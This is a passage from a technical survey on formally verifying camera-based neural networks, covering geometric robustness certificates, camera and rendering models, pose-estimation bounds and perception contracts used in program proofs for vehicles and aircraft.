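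Using a separate slope constant for each subinterval gives a much tighter result. Between 0 and 0.1 the slope never exceeds 0.06, and using 0.06 instead of 0.6 shrinks the shift with 20 subintervals from −0.029 to −0.002.

### What DeepG and Super-DeepG certified

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified test images for all rotations up to 30° in either direction, while interval bounds certified 7.1%. For translations of up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77.0% and interval bounds certified none. Combining several changes made certification harder, and DeepG certified 34% with 5% scaling, 5° rotation and small changes in contrast and brightness.

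To help certification, Balunović and colleagues trained these networks on transformed images, and also against pixel noise because the slack in the linear bounds acts like noise on the input. With standard training, the same network design reached only 12% for the two-pixel translations.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) redesigned the calculation for graphics processors in a tool called Super-DeepG. They prove that the best lower line always touches at least one sampled value, since otherwise it could move up and fit better. For a single parameter, the tool can therefore replace the linear programming solver with a formula that gives the best slope through each sample, and keep the best of these lines. To calculate the shift, DeepG repeatedly splits whichever subinterval has the worst bound, whereas Super-DeepG fixes the number of subintervals in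 advance and processes them all at once. For the hand-worked pixel, 60 subintervals keep the shift within 0.01.

| Images and rotation range | Certified | Super-DeepG, per image | DeepG, per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | 0.40 s | 210.72 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 65% | 7.58 s | 2,389.70 s |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | 18% | 3.73 s | does not scale to it |

Both tools certified the same share of images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The percentages are of the first 100 test images, including those that the network misclassified without any rotation. On MNIST, the network classified 98 of the 100 correctly, and all 98 received a certificate. On CIFAR-10, it classified 74 correctly. The time differences are partly due to hardware, because DeepG cannot use a GPU and ran on an older CPU. The TinyImageNet network, which classifies small photographs, was not trained for geometric robustness.

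To cover ±30°, Super-DeepG divided the range into 60 intervals of one degree and counted an image as certified only if all 60 proofs succeeded. Neighbouring intervals share an end point, so no angle falls between them. With intervals of 6°, the share of certified images dropped to 86%, because a straight line fits a longer stretch of curve less well. Short intervals do not make up for bounds that treat pixels independently. A fast interval-based tool certified only 23% of images on the CIFAR-10 network, even with intervals of 0.00002°.

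### Two lines instead of one

A single line fits badly when a pixel darkens and then brightens again. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) bound each pixel from below by the largest of several lines and from above by the smallest of several, using two lines on each side in practice. They fit each line to its own part of the range, but require it to stay on the correct side of the sampled values across the whole range. They then shift the bounds as DeepG does.

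For the pixel worked out by hand, the best two lower lines before any shift are 0.425 + 0.3θ and 0.425 − 0.3θ, which touch the curve at θ = 0.5 and θ = −0.5. They reduce the average gap between the curve and its lower bound from 0.1 to 0.025. On the upper side, a horizontal line at 0.8 is already the best that any number of lines can do, because the set of allowed pixel values has to stay convex, and the upper edge of a convex set containing this curve cannot follow the dip in the middle.

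The tighter bounds can certify many more images when the verifier handles the whole range at once. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, Batten and colleagues certified 48% of 50 images for 10° rotations with the tighter bounds, compared with 20% with single lines. For small translations, the share rose from zero to 32%. These results relied on the verifier VENUS, which accepts several lines per pixel but took about 17 minutes on average for each rotation query.

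Batten and colleagues preferred this approach to cutting the range into many pieces because every piece requires another call to the verifier. Super-DeepG's speed weakens that argument, at least for rotations of small images. With 6° intervals on MNIST, Super-DeepG reaches 86%, below the published piecewise-linear result of 91%. But it is fast enough to use 1° intervals, and with those it reaches 98% in 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 28.3 seconds for the piecewise-linear method.

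### Moving the camera in front of a flat scene

Rotating a picture about its centre has the same effect as rolling the camera about its line of sight. Most other camera movements change the perspective. As a camera approaches a runway, for instance, the near end grows faster in the image than the far end. Durand, Gariel and colleagues at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence extended the piecewise-linear method to movements that change the perspective in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026).

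Their method requires a formula from the camera's position and orientation to the pixels, and a flat scene has one. Two pictures of the same plane from different viewpoints are related by a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that maps points in one picture to points in the other:

```
H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹
```

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre. R and t are the rotation and translation of the camera between the two views. The vector n is perpendicular to the plane, and d is the plane's distance from the first camera position. Multiplying (u, v, 1) by H and dividing the first two components of the result by the third gives the new position of pixel (u, v). The division accounts for depth and produces the perspective effect. To make the new picture, the program applies the inverse of H to each of its pixels, looks up the resulting point in the reference photograph, and blends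 the four nearest pixels as before.

For yaw, a turn to the left or right, the matrix reduces to simple trigonometry. Let F be the focal length in pixels and ψ the yaw. A pixel at horizontal angle a from the centre of the view takes its new content from angle a + ψ in the reference photograph, so the lookup point's horizontal distance from the image centre is F·tan(a + ψ). A picture 32 pixels wide with a 60° field of view has F ≈ 27.7. At its centre, a yaw of 1° moves the lookup point by half a pixel, 5° by 2.4 pixels and 10° by 4.9 pixels.

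If the camera only rotates, the formula holds even when the scene is not flat, because near and distant objects shift together in the image. If the camera also changes position, near objects shift more than distant ones, and the formula holds only for points in the plane.

With the formula in place, Durand and colleagues sampled, fitted, bounded and shifted as before, then passed the bounds to VENUS. For MNIST, the share of 100 test images with a certificate fell quickly as the yaw range grew:

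| Yaw from 0 up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

The degrees here are only nominal, because Durand and colleagues estimated a focal length for each benchmark to get reasonable angles. A different focal length would change the values in the table.

For a network that classifies German traffic signs, Durand and colleagues obtained no certificate for any image under any of six movements: roll, pitch and yaw up to 5°, and translations up to 1 m along each axis. VENUS timed out on 178 of these queries, so a counterexample may not exist in every case. They note that traffic-sign networks are also known to be fragile under simple pixel noise.

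Their most realistic test used a pilot-assistance classifier that detects whether the runway is visible. They trained it on 32 × 32 pixel images of landing approaches, without any robustness objective, and it classified 594 of 656 test images correctly. They could certify only 16% of images under 10 cm translations and 1% under 1° rotations. The effect of a 10 cm translation on the pixels depends on the camera's height. By their formula, a 10 cm climb moves the lookup point at the edge of such an image by about 0.8 pixels if the camera starts at 2 m, and by about 0.03 pixels if it starts at 50 m.

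In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected a soundness error in the piecewise-linear code. The constant L must be at least as large as the slope of the gap between pixel and line, which can reach the sum of their two slopes, but the code had left out the line's slope. If L is too small, the shift can be too small, and the verifier may then prove a property of a set that omits some of the rotated images. Cohen and colleagues take the slope constants for Super-DeepG from the earlier piecewise-linear implementation, so anyone who uses Super-DeepG in a program proof should check for the same omission.

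### From one photograph to a set of states

Suppose someone took the reference photograph x0 in state s0. For any other state s, let κ(s) be the change in the camera's position and orientation from s0 to s. A certificate over the range B then leads to a Hoare triple under these premises:

```
range premise    κ(s) is in B, for every s that satisfies P
warp premise     every pixel of g(s, e) is within η of the same pixel of W(x0, κ(s)),
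                 for every s that satisfies P and every e in E
certificate      f(x) = c, for every κ in B and every image x whose pixels are
                 all within η of W(x0, κ)
---------------------------------------------------------------------------------
conclusion       {P} e := any element of E; x := g(s, e); a := f(x) {a = c}
```

This is the rule for network calls, where the certified region R is the set of all images within η of some transformed reference image. The published certificates are for η = 0. The warp premise is then false for any real camera, because a single pixel that differs by one brightness step puts the image outside the set. The linear bounds contain some images outside this set, but nobody chose that slack to match a sensor, and it varies from pixel to pixel.

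Adding a positive η requires only lowering each lower line by η and raising each upper line by η before calling the verifier. With η = 0.02, the lower bound of 0.471 for the hand-worked pixel becomes 0.451. The verifier then has more images to cover, so the share of photographs with a certificate cannot rise.

Whoever writes the proof must then argue that the image of the scene in state s matches the transformed photograph to within η. This requires a flat, unoccluded scene, the same lighting, and correct pixels at the border.

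For a runway seen from far away, assuming that the scene is flat may be the smallest difficulty. If a level camera with F = 27.7 climbs from 50 m to 60 m above the ground, the homography misplaces the roof of a 20 m building 1,000 m ahead by about a tenth of a pixel. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide with the same field of view, the error would be almost 7 pixels. Traffic signs are harder because the trees and houses around a sign lie far behind its plane. When a car drives towards the sign, the sign grows in the picture while the background barely changes, and no single homography describes both. Certificates based on randomised smoothing, which hold only with a stated probability, can use a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene instead of a plane.

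New objects in view also break the premise. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, certified a network that locates 23 points on a parked aircraft, allowing for people or vehicles in the picture. They represent the possible images as all weighted averages of the original photograph and up to four altered copies, each with an object pasted in. At their loosest tolerance, they certified 97% of cases with four objects beside the aircraft, but only 51.6% with four objects that overlapped it. The weighted averages include semi-transparent versions of a person at a chosen spot, but generally not the same person one step to the left. The certificates therefore cover only particular occlusions and cannot support the assertion "anyone may stand anywhere near the aircraft".

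The method is better suited to uniform changes in lighting. DeepG can treat brightness and contrast as parameters alongside rotation, and Luo and Liu certified brightness shifts of up to 2 steps out of 255. A shadow across half the runway changes the light unevenly, so it needs its own model or a larger η.

When a camera turns right, the right edge of its image shows things that were outside the reference photograph. The benchmarks fill this missing strip with black, grey or copied pixels, and the choice affects the results. For yaw up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images with black borders and 42% with mirrored ones. Neither border matches what the camera would record. One solution is to take a wider reference photograph and certify the network on its central part, so that the new pixels come from the real scene. In the 32-pixel example, a margin of 4 pixels on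 each side is enough for 5° of yaw.

### A precondition for a runway approach

Suppose a verifier has certified the answer "runway visible" for a photograph taken 1,000 m before the runway threshold, on the centre line and 52 m up, roughly on a 3° descent path. The certificate has to cover every combination of forward movement up to 10 cm and yaw up to 1° to the right. Two separate certificates would cover a camera that only moves forward or only turns, but not one that does both. Durand and colleagues varied one parameter at a time in their benchmark runs.

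The assertion P about the aircraft's state is then:

```
position     999.9 to 1,000 m before the threshold of this runway,
             on the centre line, 52 m above the runway
attitude     roll and pitch as in the photograph, yaw 0 to 1° to the right of it
```

The set E must exclude all conditions that break the warp premise:

```
scene        buildings, trees and slopes shift the pixels by no more than η allows
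objects      no aircraft, vehicle, cloud or rain that is absent from the photograph,
             and nothing from the photograph is missing
light        same sun, shadows, runway lights and exposure
border       pixels that enter at the edge match those used in the certificate
camera       same lens and focal length, clean glass
total error  all remaining differences, including noise, add up to at most η per pixel
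```

With these definitions, the triple {P} e := any element of E; x := g(s, e); a := f(x) {a = "runway visible"} is valid. The label premise is also easy to check, since a turn of 1° does not hide a runway near the middle of the picture. The flight software can establish P from its navigation data if those data are accurate enough, but it cannot establish the conditions on E, which remain assumptions of the proof.

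P is also extremely narrow. It fixes the height and lateral position exactly, so an aircraft would almost never satisfy it. Even with ranges for those two coordinates, an aircraft flying at 70 m/s with a camera taking 30 frames a second moves 2.3 m between frames, so a 10 cm range would include only about one frame in 23. Covering the last kilometre in a corridor 10 m wide and 4 m high with 10 cm cubes would take 40 million reference photographs for one range of yaw and one kind of weather. If only 16% of photographs yield a certificate for a 10 cm translation, most of the corridor would remain uncovered.

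The training labels create a further gap. Durand and colleagues labelled a runway as visible if it filled more than 25 pixels and as not visible if it filled less than one, and left out everything in between. The runway grows through those sizes during an approach. Nobody has defined the right answer for these states, so a certificate there would prove only that the network's answer stays constant.

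## Modelling the camera to verify sets of states

A model of the camera can go in front of the network as extra layers, so that the verifier searches over states and environment conditions instead of images. For a set C of states, the query is

> for every s in C and every e in E, f(g(s, e)) is in Y.

If the verifier proves this, the triple {s in C} e := any element of E; x := g(s, e); y := f(x) {y is in Y} holds. Because C is a state-level assertion, the proof needs neither a certified ball nor a preimage. For the two-pixel camera, this method proved the right answer down to 1 cm from the lane centre, whereas using balls around normal-brightness images proved it only down to 25 cm.

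The difficulty moves into g. Researchers either train a network to imitate the camera or compute images from a description of the scene.

### A network that draws runways

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained an imitation camera for a Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. The images come from a flight simulator, with the camera on the right wing. The controller's network reads an 8 × 16 pixel image and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line (the crosstrack error) and its heading error θ. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. Verifying the controller directly on images would involve 128 input dimensions and require a definition of which points in that space look like a runway.

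The imitation camera is a generative adversarial network. The generator, g, is trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, while the second network is trained to tell them apart. The generator's inputs are p, θ and two latent variables, written e. The latent variables have no assigned meaning, but through training they can come to represent other differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The generator and the controller together form a network with four inputs.

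Katz and colleagues trained a convolutional generator, but most verifiers could not handle it, so they trained a smaller one with four layers of 256 ReLUs to copy it. They divided the state space, which extends 11 m and 30° to either side, into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by 0.47°. For each cell, a branch-and-bound search found the lowest and highest steering angles over all states in the cell and all allowed latent values. This gives a triple with the cell as its precondition and a range of steering angles as its postcondition. The cells cover the state space without gaps, unlike certificates that transform one reference photograph.

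### From cells to a loop invariant

The steering range and the equations of motion determine which cells the aircraft could occupy after one step. To find the safe cells, Katz and colleagues mark every cell that lies off the runway, then repeatedly mark every cell from which the aircraft might enter a marked one, until there are no more to mark. An aircraft in an unmarked cell can only move to another unmarked cell, so "the aircraft is in an unmarked cell" is a loop invariant. This procedure computes the invariant, so nobody has to guess a formula such as |d| ≤ 0.7.

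The runway extends 10 m to either side of the centre line. The unmarked cells cover every position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. A mark does not prove that the aircraft would leave the runway from that state, because the analysis may include steering angles that the controller never chooses there.

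Katz and colleagues also tracked the set of possible cells forwards from all positions on the runway with heading errors below 10°. The set shrank to a small region around the centre line and stopped changing after 16 seconds.

These results concern the images that the generator can produce. To test the fidelity premise, Katz and colleagues computed the Euclidean distance from each training image to the closest such image. Changing one pixel from black to white counts as a distance of 1.

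The test showed that one version of the generator drew only the stretches of runway between the centre-line dashes. Even its closest matches were missing large parts of the dashes, so a proof that used it would not have covered an aircraft with a dash in view. The worst match from the generator that was kept had a slightly shifted runway edge, in a state near the boundary of the state space.

This is good evidence that the generator reproduces its training data, but weaker evidence about a real runway. All 10,000 images show the same 200 m stretch in the simulator, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. They also cut the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced artefacts near the limits. This removes 36% of the latent square, although they report that it barely affected the distances.

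### Less rounding between steps

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists the simplifications that made the taxiing proof tractable. The original images were 200 × 360 pixels in colour, and the convolutional generator had to be replaced by its smaller copy. Even so, the analysis included many states that the aircraft could not reach, for two reasons.

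The first loss occurs within a single step, when the 2021 method bounds the next heading by adding the largest heading in the cell to the effect of the largest steering angle. These two extremes never occur together, because the controller steers against the heading error. Cai and colleagues instead analyse the generator, the controller and the motion as one function, which preserves the relationship between heading and steering.

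Precision is also lost between steps, when the method rounds the possible states outwards to whole cells. Cai and colleagues reduce this by unrolling the loop: they chain two or more copies of the whole system and round only at the end. On the taxiing problem, the savings were large but expensive:

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell in two steps | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
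| Separate intervals (2021) | 55 | 661 | not given |
| One step as a single function | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Two steps as a single function | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The two-step method's final set is closed under two passes of the loop, but not necessarily under one. An invariant for a Hoare proof must therefore also include the cells that the aircraft can occupy between the two passes, and the algorithm records these cells. In a test with cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

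Rounding hurt the results more in a second example, an emergency brake for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its cells are 0.6 m long and 0.3 m/s wide, and the controller acts every 0.05 s. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 cm in that time. If it starts close enough to the next cell, it can cross the boundary, and the method then treats that whole cell as reachable. The possible position can therefore advance by 0.6 m every 0.05 s, or 12 m/s, even though the car is almost stationary. The one-step method could not prove any cell safe.

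Longer chains and slower control both help, since the car then moves further between roundings. The grid has 10,000 cells:

| Network and control rate | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 per second | 3,463 | 0 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 per second | 3,521 | 390 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 6,035 | 348 |
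| Transformer, 10 per second | 3,517 | 390 | 5,707 | 776 |

Slower control makes the proof much easier but the car slightly less safe. The transformer version, whose generator produces 32 × 32 colour images, took about 3,600 hours for three steps. Adding a third state variable, divided into 100 parts, would multiply the number of cells by 100.

The braking proofs cover very little variation in the environment. The architecture table gives the generator's four latent variables a standard normal distribution, but the verification restricts each one to ±0.01. A standard normal variable falls in that range about 0.8% of the time, and four independent ones all do so about four times in a billion. The proofs therefore come close to covering a single image per distance. As evidence that the generated images are realistic, Cai and colleagues offer sample pairs of real and generated images, and they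 acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

### Rendering a range of camera positions at once

A computed camera relies on geometry instead of training data. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) start from a Gaussian splat scene, which represents a place as many thousands of blurred, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Software fits the blobs to ordinary photographs and can then draw the scene from new viewpoints. Their tool, AbstractSplat, takes a range of camera positions or angles and computes a lower and an upper bound on the colour of every pixel.

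To draw a pixel, the program moves each blob into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image plane, calculates its opacity at that pixel, and blends the blobs from front to back. The tool carries linear bounds through these steps, as linear bound propagation does inside a network. Most of the operations are standard, but two needed new methods.

The opacity step inverts a matrix that describes the blob's shape in the image. For a long, thin blob this matrix is nearly singular, so a small uncertainty in its entries can cause a large uncertainty in the inverse. Li and colleagues replace the usual formula for the inverse with a series of additions and multiplications plus a bound on the remainder. In one example, this reduced the gap between the bounds from 1.22 to 0.70, close to the gap of 0.66 found by sampling.

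Blending is hard to bound because the order of the blobs may change as the camera moves. Suppose a red and a blue blob, each with opacity 0.8, cover a pixel, and either could be in front. The red part of the pixel is 0.8 if red is in front and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it is behind. A bound based on a sorted list has to allow red in both positions at once, which gives up to 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96. AbstractSplat instead compares the blobs in pairs to determine which one can hide the other. The red blob then contributes between 0.16 and 0.8 and the blue blob contributes no red, so the bound is exact.

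Li and colleagues measure tightness by the distance between the upper and lower colours of each pixel, averaged over the image. The largest possible value is 1.73, for a pixel that could be anything from black to white.

| Scene | Blobs | Camera range | Image | Time | Average gap | Gap found by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | position, 0.1 | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
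| Pine trees | 113,368 | one axis, 10 | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Airport | 878,217 | one angle, 0.001 rad | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Garden | 524,407 | one axis, 0.05 | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |

For the bulldozer, 0.1 corresponds to 10 cm. The airport row is the most discouraging for a program proof. A turn of 0.001 radians is about 0.06°, and the sampled images hardly differ. But a gap of 0.40, shared equally among the three colours, is about 59 brightness steps in each, while many robustness benchmarks allow only 2 in either direction. Splitting the camera range into smaller parts tightens the bounds but takes longer, and the two slowest rows already use 20 and 200 parts.

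Li and colleagues compute bounds on the image but do not verify a network or a control loop. A verifier might do better than these gaps suggest, because the tool first computes each pixel's bounds as functions of the camera position. A network analysis that kept those functions could use the fact that all pixels depend on the same position.

The soundness theorem relates the bounds to the splat renderer. Li and colleagues checked it by rendering random views of the same splat scene, and the bounds contained every one. This tests the code but not how well the splats match the real place, and they report no measured error against photographs. The lighting is fixed by the original photographs, although the tool accepts ranges for the blobs' colours, positions and opacities. In one test, a pair of trees could stand anywhere along a 1 m line. Fidelity can also conflict with tight bounds. Thin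 blobs loosened the bounds so much that Li and colleagues retrained one scene with a penalty on them. The retrained scene is a different camera model, so its fidelity would need a separate check.

### Scenes with several moving parts

Simple scenes can be modelled without blobs. Estornell and colleagues split a picture into objects that each move by their own rule. Their hardest example is Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms. The first arm's picture rotates with its joint angle, while the second's rotates with its own angle and shifts with the end of the first arm. The state therefore determines every transformation. DeepG supplies linear bounds for each object's pixels and for its mask, which records how much of each pixel the object covers.

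A blending formula combines the parts of the picture into pixel values. If an arm of brightness 0.1 covers between 20% and 60% of a pixel on a white background, the pixel's brightness lies between 0.46 and 0.82. Linear bound propagation then carries the pixel bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to produce a box that contains every possible next state.

Bounding one 100 × 100 colour image took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart and 26 seconds for Acrobot. Estornell and colleagues give joint angles of 45 to 50° and 10 to 13° as an example input. The resulting boxes stayed informative for several time steps but loosened with every step, fastest for Acrobot's second arm and for the largest images. Each image size had its own controller, so the looser bounds for the largest images may be due to a more erratic controller as well as the extra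 pixels.

Here the state alone determines the image, and E contains effectively no weather, lighting or noise, which suits a simulator. Estornell and colleagues call moving from simulation to reality an open problem, and their method requires a scene that someone can divide into known objects. They also describe an earlier tool, NNLander-VeriF, which derives rigorous image constraints from a continuous range of camera poses. It handles only one kind of change, a rotation combined with a translation, so it could not represent two arms that turn separately.

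### From one image back to the possible states

All these methods start from a set of states and bound the network's output. A program that has just received an image x instead needs the set of states that could have produced x, which is the existential preimage of the single point x. This set could not serve as a precondition, but it is the right postcondition because the image has already arrived, so the true state must be one that could have produced it.

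Let D be a region known to contain the state, and let locate(x) return a set that includes every state in D from which x could come. Then

> {s in D} e := any element of E; x := g(s, e); S := locate(x) {s in D and s in S}.

The program can now test whether an action is safe for every state in S. If the test succeeds, the action is safe for the true state, even though the program never identifies that state.

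The two-pixel camera shows how useful this is. With pixel noise of up to 0.02, the difference x1 − x2 equals 0.4d to within 0.04, so the offset d lies within 0.1 m of m = (x1 − x2)/0.4. Brightness cancels. Let the program steer by m instead of by the classifier's answer:

```
x := g(d, e)
m := (x1 − x2) / 0.4
w := any value with |w| ≤ 0.1
d := d − m + w
```

After each pass, |d| is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 m. Within that range no correction exceeds 0.3 m, which is the distance the classifier's program moved. At this noise level, the classifier's certificates could establish a bound of only 0.8 m. The improvement comes from using the image to measure the offset, whereas the classifier outputs only its sign.

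*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) does this for a camera's full pose, which consists of three position coordinates and three angles. The method requires a flat target of known shape, such as a runway number or a traffic sign, and an event-based camera, which responds to changes in brightness and detects edges well. Each pixel in the image is either on or off.

The tool does most of its work before the camera is in use. It divides the range of poses into boxes and computes, for each box, all the pixels the target might switch on. When an image arrives, the tool discards every box whose poses could not have produced it. It then shrinks the remaining boxes by working backwards from the corners of the target. If a corner must lie in one of a few pixels, the tool can remove parts of the box whose poses would put the corner elsewhere.

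| Target | Images | Boxes prepared | Time per image | Share of pose volume left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway number "30", simulated | 100 | 5,979 | 2.8 s | 0.16% |
| Runway stripes, simulated | 100 | 1,405 | 2.1 s | 0.64% |
| Vehicle sign, real camera | 138 | 666 | 3.4 s | 5.54% |
| Vehicle sign, after noise removal | 138 | 666 | 2.1 s | 1.17% |

The returned set always contained the true pose. But the sets are looser than their volumes suggest, because the volumes are six-dimensional. A box with 0.16% of the volume and an equal share of every axis would span about a third of each range, and one with 1.17% would span nearly half. The actual sets may have other shapes, so a program that depends on one coordinate should request the range of that coordinate.

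This is the most direct test of a camera model described so far, because it uses real images. A motion-capture system recorded the true poses. The model allows up to 3,072 of the 307,200 pixels to be wrong, a limit that Ladner and colleagues determined empirically. They also assume that the target is clearly visible and that noise never switches off a pixel on its edge. Success on all 138 images supports these assumptions for this sign in this room. Even if the images were a random sample, a failure rate of about 2% could have gone unnoticed.

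If the returned set is empty, an assumption has failed, because no pose in D explains the image. The assumptions can also fail when the set is nonempty. In the earlier example, sun and shadow turned the image of a car half a metre right of centre into (0.7, 0.3), and the two-pixel program would wrongly place that car within 0.1 m of d = 1.

### A pose network with a proved error bound

The same postcondition can take a simpler form, which states only that the estimate's error stays within a fixed bound. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) train a network to estimate the pose and then prove such a bound. Their camera model, the geometric generative model, has the structure of a neural network but no trained parameters. Its constants come from the camera's focal length and resolution and from the corners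 of the target.

The model must compute which pixels lie inside each polygon of the target. For each pixel and edge, it calculates a number whose sign indicates which side of the edge the pixel is on. The pixel is inside a convex polygon if all the signs agree, which is true exactly when the sum of the numbers' absolute values equals the absolute value of their sum. Since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), this test uses operations that network verifiers already support.

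To prove the error bound, Santa Cruz and colleagues generate an image for every pose on a grid and record the network's largest error, m. They then extend the result to the poses between grid points:

> error bound = (h + δ)(L_g · L_f + 1) + m

Here h is the grid spacing, L_g limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L_f limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. δ is the largest distance between two poses that switch on the same pixels. Apart from δ, the formula is the sum of three distances. The true pose is within h of a grid pose, the estimate for that grid pose is within m of it, and moving from the grid pose to the true pose changes the estimate by at most L_g · L_f · h.

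If L_g · L_f is 19, h is 0.01 m, m is 0.05 m and δ is negligible, the bound is 0.25 m, the sensor error that the cross-wind proof assumed. A certified pose network could justify that assumption for a car that locates itself by camera. The grid takes the most work, because halving h in six dimensions requires 64 times as many images.

Santa Cruz and colleagues restrict the guarantee to poses in which the whole target is visible and the real image differs from the ideal one in only a limited number of pixels. They also exclude ambiguous orientations. For example, a plain octagonal sign looks the same after a 45° roll, so no estimator could tell the two poses apart. In a cluttered scene, a separate certified detector must first find the target. They report errors consistent with the certified bound on event-camera images of a traffic sign.

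### Turning measured error into a margin

A margin can cover the errors of these models, as the pixel noise of 0.02 could for the two-pixel formula. If every real image were within Euclidean distance r of some image the taxiing generator produces for the same state, the verifier could check f(g(s, e) + n) for every n of length at most r. Katz and colleagues leave such noise to future work. The query would again range over all 128 pixel dimensions, though linear bound propagation handles them better than a search that divides the inputs into boxes.

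The margin has to keep the Euclidean form. A distance of 1 might be a change of 0.09 in each of the 128 pixels, or a change from black to white in a single pixel. With a margin of 1, separate margins for each pixel would have to let every pixel change from black to white, which would admit every possible image.

Errors at edges call for a different kind of margin. If the model draws the runway's edge half a pixel from where the camera sees it, some pixels can be badly wrong although the picture is almost right. It is cheaper to treat the image as a correct picture of a slightly different state:

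> every real image in state s equals g(s′, e) + n, for some s′ within ρ of s, some e in E and some small n

The proof then verifies each cell enlarged by ρ on every side. For the taxiing problem, a ρ of one cell width would require new verifier runs only for any small remaining n. Each cell would take the combined steering range of the 3 × 3 block around it. Since the worst match that Katz and colleagues found was a shifted edge, most of the generator's error may consist of such shifts. The same approach would suit splat scenes and the Acrobot pictures, where small misalignments are also likely. With binary images, the margin is the number of wrong pixels, and both pose estimation methods already include such a margin.

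Photographs taken at known positions can refute a proposed margin of any form but cannot prove it. They can support a bound that holds with a stated probability, or one that a network learns from data, but using either bound changes what the Hoare triple asserts.

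## Perception contracts and state-dependent error bounds

A program proof can do without a camera model if someone bounds the network's output directly in each state. Such a bound is a perception contract. It assigns to every state s a set M(s) of outputs and has to meet two conditions, which Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call conformance and correctness. With I as the loop invariant, they are:

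```
conformance    f(g(s, e)) is in M(s), for every s in I and every e in E
correctness    for every s in I and every y in M(s), the rest of the loop body ends in I
```

Each condition is a Hoare triple:

```
{s in I}  e := any element of E; x := g(s, e); y := f(x)  {s in I and y in M(s)}
{s in I and y in M(s)}  control and motion  {s in I}
```

The loop body runs the two programs in sequence, so the two triples together imply that I is an invariant. The first triple is a claim about the camera and the network. It has the same form as the call rule's conclusion, with M(s) in place of the fixed set Y. The second triple does not involve the camera or the network, so it is an ordinary proof obligation about a controller and a model of the vehicle's motion.

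Enlarging M(s) makes conformance easier to satisfy but correctness harder. If M(s) contains every possible output, any network conforms, but correctness usually fails. At the other extreme, where M(s) contains only the exact answer, correctness just requires a controller that is safe with perfect perception, but no real network conforms.

### Errors that a controller can tolerate

Suppose a network estimates the car's offset d as m metres, and the program corrects half of that in each pass:

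```
m := f(x)
w := any value with |w| ≤ 0.1
d := d − 0.5·m + w
```

To keep |d| ≤ 0.7 in any wind, |d − 0.5m| must be at most 0.6. The largest correct contract is therefore

> M(d) = all m from 2d − 1.2 to 2d + 1.2.

At the lane centre, the estimate may be wrong by up to 1.2 m in either direction. At 0.7 m left of centre, it may be up to 0.5 m too low or 1.9 m too high. The limit is larger for high estimates because they steer the car back across the lane, where it has room. A single error bound for all states would have to be 0.5 m.

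*ATOM-CBF* (2025) treats perception error as an unknown function of the state, whereas an earlier control method assumes a fixed error bound. Geng and Waite (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, likewise observe that perception errors vary greatly with the state and use this variation to get tighter high-confidence bounds.

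### Learning a contract from images

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) began this line of work in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. They fitted the centre of each set M(s) to data by regression, then made the set as large as the safety requirement allowed. They checked correctness with the program analyser CBMC, but for conformance they only measured how closely the contract matched the real perception software. The match exceeded 90% in some conditions and was poor in parts of the state space.

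Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, learned contracts with more flexible shapes. Their main example is a simulated electric vehicle in a 4 m lane. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and further software turns them into estimates of the vehicle's offset and heading. The method has four steps:

1. They generated 24,144 images from known positions, on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. Each image gave a pair: the true offset and heading, and the estimates.
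2. They labelled a pair "good" if the controller, acting on the estimates, preserved the invariant.
3. A learning algorithm built a decision tree that accepted the good pairs and rejected the bad ones.
4. The optimisation solver Gurobi searched for a pair that the tree accepted but that broke the invariant. If it found one, they labelled it bad and returned to step 3.

The invariant combines offset and heading error into one distance from the ideal position and requires that this distance never increase. Even a very accurate network violates this requirement near the lane centre, because a tiny error there can place the car on the wrong side of the line. Astorga and colleagues therefore let the distance grow as long as it stays below a threshold.

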